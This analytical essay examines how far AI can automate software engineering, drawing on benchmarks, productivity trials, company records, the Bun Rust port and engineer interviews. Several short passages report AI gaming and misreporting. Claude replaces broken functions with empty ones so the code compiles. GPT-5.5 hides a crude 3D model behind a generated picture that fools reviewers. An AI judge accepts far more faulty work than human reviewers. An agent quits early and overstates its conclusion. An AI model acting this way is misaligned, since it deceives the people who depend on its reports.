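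Even a sound test checks only whether the code works. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), maintainers of three of the benchmark's open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, for reasons that included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, and the estimate of one half is adjusted for that.

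The study covers models from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current models may do better. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments. If most of the rejected changes could have been fixed in a few minutes, the result would be stronger evidence of the need for review than of the limits of AI. A team that used the test score to predict how much code it could accept without review would have overestimated by about a factor of two.

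Models still have some room to improve on newer coding benchmarks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, compared with 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, scored 56.3%.

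### Tasks from inside AI companies

A company can avoid some of these problems by looking at how agents perform on its own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up to its September report, estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help. The success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

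These rates are much lower than METR's results would suggest. The curve through METR's two values for Mythos Preview gives a success rate of about 81% for a task near the middle of OpenAI's shorter range, and about 71% for one near the middle of the longer range. If OpenAI's agents followed a curve of the same type, their 50% horizon in October would have been a little over two hours, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in May.

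The comparison is rough because the models come from different companies and OpenAI's hours are estimates, possibly for staff who already know the systems. A task that takes such a person three hours might take one of METR's testers a day. But the lower success rates are also consistent with real work being messier than a test.

Success rates varied widely around the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. The agents did worst of the three on this software engineering work, even though AI is usually thought to be best at coding. Success therefore depends on the particular system and how well someone can specify the change, as well as on whether the task involves code.

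Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do. He says that benchmark designers tend to choose clear-cut tasks because a program can score them, and that the gap between benchmarks and actual work is growing. The OpenAI figures support his claim that the gap is large, but they are weaker evidence that it is growing, since they cover only a few months at one company. They also show that success on the longer tasks nearly tripled between March and October.

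Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The tasks aren't a sample of software engineering, but the people who set the standard would have had to use the results.

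### Whole freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI can complete a whole freelance project to a standard that a paying client would accept. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the job site Upwork. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three trained reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which most of the reviewers judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

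The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. That is less than Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, but the success rates have mostly been far below 50%.

| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) described the first result as near the floor. The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The current figure comes from comparisons that Anthropic published on 9 November, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

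Some of the increase up to July came from a better test set-up. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 had $150. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. These changes make the models harder to compare, though an employer would presumably use the better set-up.

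The index is only indirect evidence about software engineers. It includes data analysis and web applications, but also architecture, animation, audio and jewellery design, so poor drawing can lower an agent's score. It excludes any project that requires talking to the client, which is a considerable part of an engineer's job, and it doesn't test whether someone can maintain the work a year later. The 41.3% figure could therefore be too low or too high for software.

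On the RLI, AI's success rate was flat or rose slightly with the time people had needed for a project, so neither Ord's model nor METR's curve fits the data. Agents couldn't reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer coding tasks are harder for AI. In a job that mixes coding with other work, however, the last tasks left to people may be short ones.

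Checking may be among the parts of the job that still need a person. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human reviewers and adjusted it to match their verdicts on four earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the reviewers accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge mostly ranked the models in the right order, so it could help track progress, but a client who relied on it would have paid for a lot of unacceptable work.

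In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a reviewer had to open the model in the right software and look at it from several sides. AI judges still had trouble doing that, for the same reason that AI workers had trouble building the model.

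## Experiments and production records on engineers' output

Benchmarks test AI working alone, but most engineers still work alongside it, so researchers have also measured how AI affects those engineers' productivity. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a fourfold gain, partly because AI improved between studies and partly because the studies measured different things.

### METR's trial of early 2025

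Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on their own open-source projects. Each developer listed the tasks they planned to do. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Since the same people worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers couldn't explain the result.

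In the original study, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), according to METR's account of the follow-up (2026). The developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, according to a later METR survey report (2026), which implies that they thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because it comes from a small group of people using tools from early 2025 and coding agents have improved a great deal since. The finding that engineers misjudged AI's effect on their speed may hold up longer, since an engineer who has just finished a task with AI still can't observe how long it would have taken without it.

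### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 codebases. Tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

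A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few large tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand and two that take 20 hours each. AI cuts the small tasks to 1.8 hours each and the large ones to two hours each. The whole list takes 56 hours by hand and 18.4 hours with AI, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the small tasks to the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

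Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, working without AI looks faster than it was. Recording time became difficult because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join. These problems will get worse as AI takes over more of the job, since such trials always need people willing to work without it.

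### A company that set out to double its output

Researchers can study production records without asking anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) per engineer per month.

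The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

Not all of that increase was necessarily due to AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and allowed for changes among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Suppose an engineer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. The engineer's output rose 1.5-fold and the colleagues' 1.2-fold, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison:

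| Comparison | Pull requests per developer, relative to before |
|---|---|
| All active developers, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 times |
| The same developer after nine months with AI | 1.99 times |
| The same developer at April 2026 levels of AI use, allowing for company-wide changes in each month | 1.46 times |
| Average since starting to use AI, compared only with developers who hadn't yet started | 1.14 or 1.18 times, depending on the method |

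He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. The two lowest figures aren't statistically significant at the 5% level. They are also probably too low, because the methods behind them attribute the company's steep rise in output in early 2026 to the calendar, even though AI use was rising steeply at the same time. But 1.46 could be too high, because developers chose how much to use AI, and the more productive ones may simply use it more.

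By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. But if engineers' hours stayed the same, each pull request still took 48% of the human time it used to take, assuming a gain of 2.09 times, or 68%, assuming a gain of 1.46 times. Pull requests had also become larger, so the time needed for a given amount of code fell further than the time per pull request.

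The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that engineers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests that fixed bugs increased faster than those that added features. The company's records don't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

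Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Many companies depend mainly on old code, so this firm's average gain may not reflect the gain they would see. The firm was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on it. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, or about $19 for each pull request in April 2026.

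### What happened to code review

For every 100 pull requests the company opened in early 2025, it opened 310 a year later, but it had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, so the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

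The share of changes the company later reversed stayed roughly the same. This is some evidence that the company could safely do less human review, but it is weaker than the defect-rate comparison that Chan et al. proposed, because the company may have reduced review only for its safest changes, and reversals don't count faults that nobody has found yet. He et al. conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

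By the end of the period, about a third of the company's pull requests had no human review, and the records don't show whether the rest needed it. Interviews with engineers are a better source on why people still do reviews.

### From code to releases

A pull request is still several steps away from software that someone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured AI's effect at each step. They matched every developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison, because many could have been using AI privately.

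The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task on their own and produce a finished pull request. The table shows the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after a developer started using the tool.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
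|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Adding up the commits row gives the study's headline figure of a 180% increase in coding activity. Adding up the releases row gives 30%.

The gain shrinks because each step combines the output of the step before with work that AI has not sped up as much. If AI writes three new features for the online shop in a week, someone still has to fit them together, test them with real payments and decide that they are ready for customers. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula:

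**gain at the next step = (w × A^ρ + 1 − w)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

*A* is the factor by which output at one step has grown, and *w* is how strongly the next step depends on that output. As in the earlier models, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, here between that output and the human effort at the next step. The autocomplete results best fit *w* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which gives *ρ* = −3.

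With 3.28 times as many lines of code, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files. Applying the formula to 1.54 gives 1.30 times as many commits. Repeating this three more times gives 1.19 times as many pull requests, 1.13 times as many projects and 1.09 times as many releases. Measured releases rose 1.10-fold. With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by 9.5%, compared with the 9.1% the formula gives for the code that autocomplete actually added.

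This limit is stricter than the one real teams face, because the formula holds people's effort at the later steps fixed. A developer who saves time on writing code can spend it on testing, and AI can also help with the later steps. Interactive agents raised files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts from the extra lines alone, which suggests that they were already helping with those steps.

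### How far to trust the 180% and the 30%

No single group of developers increased its commits by 180%. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022, and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. The sum for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't make releases themselves. If the sum for commits leaves them out too, commits rise by 145% and releases by 30%, which is still a large gap.

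The averages also give a developer who makes one commit a week as much weight as one who makes 20. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The most active group is probably closer to professional engineers, so 180% is likely too high for them.

Counting releases may understate what users receive. A team that releases a new version every month would still make 12 releases a year if each one contained twice as many improvements. The release figures also cover only the minority of developers who had made a release shortly before adopting the tool, and the whole study relies on public code.

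For pull requests, the 65% gain from interactive agents is close to He and colleagues' estimate of 46%. He and colleagues associate the growth in the gain with developers' accumulated use of AI, while Demirer and colleagues think better models were the main cause. Among people who took up Claude Code as soon as it came out, the effect on commits was stable at best until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and then it rose sharply. The effect of autocomplete, which ran on the same model throughout the study period, did not grow in this way.

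Better models could explain much of the growth at He and colleagues' company too. Most of its developers started using agents in the middle of 2025, so their seventh to ninth months of use fell in early 2026, just after Opus 4.5 came out. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better models from that of experience and couldn't. If models are the main cause, engineers' output should keep rising with each new model, but if experience matters more, the gain could level off once most people know how to use the tools.

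### From releases to use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang also looked at whether more new software was reaching users. Apple's App Store had been adding 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month, and by April 2026 it was adding about 100,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. A long decline in new apps on Google Play ended, while the number of new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little.

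Use of new apps didn't rise with the number released. In all three stores with usage data, the new apps released each month drew a flat or falling total of ratings or downloads in their first three months. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did little for consumers, even by giving them more choice. The claim about choice goes a little too far. When the share of new apps that pass the threshold falls from 21% to 14%, the number that pass still rises if the number of new apps grows by more than half. On the App Store, the number of new apps roughly doubled. Some users may therefore have found an app that suits them better, even though total use didn't grow.

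The extra apps may be of low quality, or people may not have time to find and try them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters for engineers because better AI could improve the apps but not give people more time to use them. App store data also reveal little about most engineers' work. They leave out software that companies build for themselves, and the study counts only the use of new apps, so its figures omit work such as making an existing banking app more reliable.

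### The dispute over speed-up inside AI laboratories

The largest estimate is from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which gave a productivity gain of about four times, based on a Slack poll of 130 staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is very unlikely on the most natural reading of the claim. On that reading, Anthropic would get as much done with its current AI as it would with no AI and employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood's own guess is about 1.55 times, with low confidence. It believes Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would also put the gain closer to 1.5 than to 4.

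Redwood also objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about the survey, not even the question staff were asked. The wording matters a great deal because staff may have been estimating how much longer their current work would take without AI, and AI changes what people choose to work on.

METR's survey from February to April 2026 supports this explanation. It asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. An engineer might correctly report that AI helped them quickly build an elaborate dashboard that would have taken days by hand, even though the team hardly needed it.

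Even the estimates of value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know the result of the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Amodei's February 2026 estimate of a 15% to 20% total speed-up was much lower than the survey results. Patel had just asked about METR's trial, in which developers felt more productive than they were. Amodei replied that the gains at Anthropic were unambiguous, because a company under such commercial pressure has no time to fool itself. This argument isn't strong, since being under pressure doesn't show how long a task would have taken without AI. Patel also asked why the company with the best coding model hadn't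 pulled steadily ahead of its rivals. Amodei answered that the speed-up six months earlier, which he estimated at 5%, had been too small to notice.

A fourfold gain and a 20% gain can both be correct if the first is about tasks and the second about the whole laboratory. Redwood Research uses a rough formula to get from the work of employees to the progress of AI:

**rate of AI progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3**

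*L* is how many times faster employees effectively work. The exponent is below 1 because research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster employees don't increase. The final third is progress from training larger models, which the formula treats as independent of employees' speed.

Suppose an engineer at a laboratory spends 20 hours a week on work that AI doesn't help with, and 20 hours using AI on work that would take 140 hours without it.

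- **Speed of the tasks:** the same week's work would take 160 hours without AI, so the engineer can truthfully report a fourfold speed-up.
- **Output of the engineer:** suppose that 120 of the 140 hours' worth of work consists of extras, such as dashboards, that are worth a fifth as much per hour as ordinary work. The week is then worth 64 ordinary hours, which is 1.6 times as much as a 40-hour week without AI.
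- **Progress of the laboratory:** if every employee gained this much, the formula gives progress 1.2 times as fast.

These three figures are close to the Anthropic poll, Redwood's guess and Amodei's estimate. By the same formula, Redwood's 1.55 corresponds to 18% faster progress, which is within Amodei's range. The match is partly luck, because Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which would give 9% to 24%. Amodei also gave his estimate about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

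If employees worked four times as fast in Redwood's sense, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic said that doubling the rate of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about a 40-fold gain. Redwood's formula gives about 5.3-fold. A company that relied on the higher number could therefore think it was much further from a dramatic acceleration than it was.

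The figures from early 2026 are already out of date. METR's November estimate is that Anthropic's rate of progress doubled, probably mostly because of AI. This is well above Amodei's figure of 15% to 20%, though the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, is not far from it.

### What each design can and can't show

To tell how close full automation is, we would need to know how many hours of human work remain. Of the studies here, only METR's trials directly compared the hours people work with AI to the hours the same kind of work takes without it. The others infer the time saved from people's output or opinions, but output per engineer can double while every change still needs an engineer.

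| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial (METR) | How much human time a task still takes with AI | The saving on tasks and among developers that stay out of the trial |
| Staff survey (METR, Anthropic) | Where people inside a company think AI helps, and whether that is changing | The real saving, or how much of the job is left |
| One company's records (He and colleagues) | How output and human review change as AI comes to write nearly all the code | Whether the remaining human work is necessary, or whether other firms would see the same |
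| Records of many developers (Demirer and colleagues) | At which steps between code and release the gains shrink | How many hours people spend on each step, or what happens in private code |
| App-store data (Demirer and colleagues) | Whether new software finds users | Whether engineering or customers' attention is the limit |
| Estimate for a whole laboratory (Amodei, Redwood Research) | Whether savings on tasks add up to faster progress | How much engineering work remains, since computing power also limits progress |

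## What human work is left: case reports and interviews

Production records measure how much more engineers produce with AI, but not what work they still do. Accounts of single projects are more useful for learning that, especially when AI did nearly everything, because the work people still did on those projects may be among the last parts of the job that AI takes over.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. His team kept having to fix crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in doing this. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of those mistakes.

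*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. When something went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

| Stage | What Claude did | What Sumner did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Wrote guides for translating Zig into Rust | Chose to translate everything at once and keep the structure, discussed the rules with Claude for about three hours, read the guides |
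| Translation | Translated 1,448 files, after a trial with three | Stopped the copies from overwriting each other's work |
| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 errors | Noticed that Claude was replacing broken functions with empty ones, and changed the instructions |
| Testing | Fixed the code until every test passed | Confirmed that the tests were really running |
| Merging | Nothing | Tried out the program and decided to accept it |

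The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation itself at about two days, so most of the rewrite's time went into getting the new program to work.

The port was unusually easy to check. The old program already did what the new one was supposed to do, so nobody had to write a specification. Bun's tests made more than a million separate checks, and they were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. Two further copies of Claude reviewed each translated file, looking only for faults.

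Even so, the version that passed every test contained at least 19 new bugs, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, and it is now widely used. Claude Code runs on Bun, and the developer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy (Willison, 2026).

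Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a full year by hand. That is about 690 working days, so his 11 days come to 1.6% of that time, a speed-up of about 60 times. This figure is probably too high, because it leaves out the repairs after the merge and assumes he worked normal hours. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He says the team would never have done the port by hand, so AI made a new project possible more than it saved time on work they would have done anyway.

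### Research questions without a test suite

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents work that had no reference version and no tests. They took one research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to processors for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

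The agents did all the engineering for the papers, including repairing their computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting. People only fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. But the researchers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

One question was how to detect that a model's data had changed since training. The agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent still had more than 100 hours left and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

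The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, when they needed to recognise which objections were fatal and start again. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent found more realistic data.

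Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They had also worked on the questions for months, and nobody tested what a person could have done in six days. The core team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. They disclosed this and published the reviews so that others could check their reading.

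Agents did much better on a research problem that came with a score. Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

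The score and Bun's tests both let the agents check whether they were getting closer to the goal. People had supplied both measures, and Bun's tests came from years of earlier work. An engineer who starts a new product usually has no such measure.

### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a more ordinary mix of work. An Epoch researcher gave AI three tasks from his own job and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

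Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data he supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about 40 comments, the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes him about two hours. One agent struggled to copy the text at all, and another copied it but made up the footnotes.

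He gave AI an even chance of being able to do the website task by late 2027, the copying task by mid-2028 and the article task by around the end of 2028. The models he tested are out of date, but Epoch tested newer ones in November and found that they still fell short of what it expects of employees.

He didn't expect to lose his job as soon as AI could do all three tasks. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast than the staff did, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks the work can keep shifting like this for a surprisingly long time, though not forever, and that people often can't identify the next bottleneck until they reach it. If he is right, forecasts based on a fixed list of tasks will tend to predict full automation too early.

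### What Anthropic's engineers hand over and keep

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They handed over work that was easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring. They kept high-level design, and decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation.

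Engineers also kept some very small tasks. One described a "cold start problem". They knew a lot about their team's code that Claude didn't, and explaining it could take longer than doing the work. Another comment was that Claude probably wasn't worth using for a task expected to take less than ten minutes.

Many described the boundary as a "moving target". Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code sessions involving code design or planning rose from 1% to 10%, and the share involving building new features rose from 14% to 37%. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21. These figures cover only how people used Claude, so they don't show that people spent less time on design themselves.

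The interviews also help explain why people still review code. One security engineer recalled a clever solution from Claude that was dangerous in a way only someone with experience would have noticed. Some staff worried that they were losing the ability to spot such problems because they wrote so little code themselves. If so, human review could become less effective even if people spent just as much time on it.

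The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to reply. The models of August 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the 20% figure is probably too low now.

### Code review and the choice of next steps

By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but all of that code has to go through review. In the survey of Microsoft developers, code review took about 5% of the week. Reviewing eight times as much code at the same pace would take 40%, so review can become the constraint.

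Anthropic responded by having Claude review every proposed change as well. In a test on past changes, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Claude can evidently find bugs that human reviewers miss, but the test doesn't show that it could replace those reviewers. Bugs that they caught never caused an incident, so the test didn't measure how many of those Claude would have missed.

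Anthropic also tested whether models could choose the next step in an investigation. For 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, it gave models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 64% for Mythos Preview (April 2026).

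The researcher had made a poor choice at all of these moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every choice were either poor or strong, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher overall only if more than 68% of the researcher's choices were poor. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative because the models faced the same moments. It suggests that their judgment is getting better, at least as Claude rates it.

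### Which remaining work a better model would remove

In these cases, people still decided what to build, checked results, supplied knowledge that nobody had written down, coordinated, and were accountable.

Sumner decided that Bun should move to Rust. A more capable model could do much of this kind of decision-making by comparing the options and predicting their effects. But it couldn't decide how lenient an online shop should be with customers who miss an instalment, because that depends on what the owners want. If the owners can explain what they want directly to an agent, they still make the decision but no longer need the engineer.

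Checking whether code does what someone asked for should take less time as models make fewer mistakes and test their own work better, but it will be harder to eliminate the need to check whether the request itself was right. One reader, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that even an AI that never made mistakes could be working from a wrong specification. Firms also need evidence that a model is reliable before they stop checking its work, so they may continue for some time after they have stopped finding many problems.

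Part of the problem with unwritten knowledge is that models can't access it. If a large customer depends on a feature that looks like a bug, and nobody has written that down, even an excellent model may remove it. Firms can reduce the problem by writing more down and letting agents keep notes from earlier work. Sumner's three hours of discussion became a guide that all the other copies of Claude could use.

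Some coordination disappears when a project needs fewer people. The engineer on the Bun port, for example, didn't have to divide the work with two others. His agents did get in each other's way, but a better model would probably avoid that without being told. People with different interests still have to reach agreement, though, and one Anthropic engineer expected to spend more time finding consensus while AI did the implementation.

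Accountability comes from laws, contracts and what customers expect, so a better model doesn't remove it. But a better model could greatly reduce the time people spend on it, since someone can take responsibility for a change after reading every line or after glancing at a summary.

### Whether deciding and delivering resist automation

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding includes working out the specification, and delivering includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. They argue that AI has already compressed execution, and that better AI won't be enough to automate the other two. Fortune (2026) describes a slide in which Narayanan shows deciding and delivering growing as execution shrinks.

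They accept that AI will make more of the decisions. But they argue that once every firm can hand a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any firm an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. They expect this to continue indefinitely because software keeps getting more complex.

They start their argument about delivery with the unreliability of current AI. In coding sessions they cite from open-source developers, only 44% of the code agents produced ended up in the developers' commits, though these developers had volunteered and may not be typical. If AI became reliable enough, they say, society could still choose to keep people accountable through laws and norms. Engineers would then be like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

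The argument that people will keep moving to harder decisions depends more on capability than its proponents suggest. It holds only if people make those decisions better than AI does. Otherwise, a firm that relies on people will lose to one that relies on AI. The argument about accountability doesn't have this weakness, but it depends on firms and governments choosing to hold people responsible, which they may not do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of changes already got no human review.

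The opposing view is that nothing structural stops agents from learning to review, test and operate software. These activities produce results that a model can learn from, such as whether a reviewer catches a fault or a service recovers. Another reader of the essay made a similar point about code, which a computer can run and test.

Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system with very little explanation. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

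Anthropic suggests that judgment, or "research taste," may be one more thing that AI fails at for a time and then gets good at. It also argues that most progress in AI comes from trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never develops good taste. But it concedes that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce good judgment about which problems to work on.

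The reply is convincing for testing, operations and much of code review, where the result is often known quickly. It is weaker for deciding what to build, because a firm may need months to learn whether customers wanted a feature and never learns how the alternative would have done. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that people will keep some role in deciding and delivering, but that role could take far fewer hours than it does now, and the people who fill it would not have to be engineers.

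### What would favour each side

Both sides expect firms to need engineers for now, so the fact that firms still employ them does little to show which side is right. The sides disagree more about what will happen as models improve.

| Work | Would favour Narayanan and Kapoor | Would favour the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Products do worse when AI chooses what to build, even with much better models | AI's choices do as well with customers as engineers' choices over several years |
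| Checking | Human reviewers keep finding serious faults that AI reviewers miss | Firms that skip human review at random see no more faults |
| Operating | People still resolve most unfamiliar failures | Agents resolve them without help |
| Accountability | Laws, insurers or customers require an engineer to examine each important change | They accept important software that no engineer has examined |

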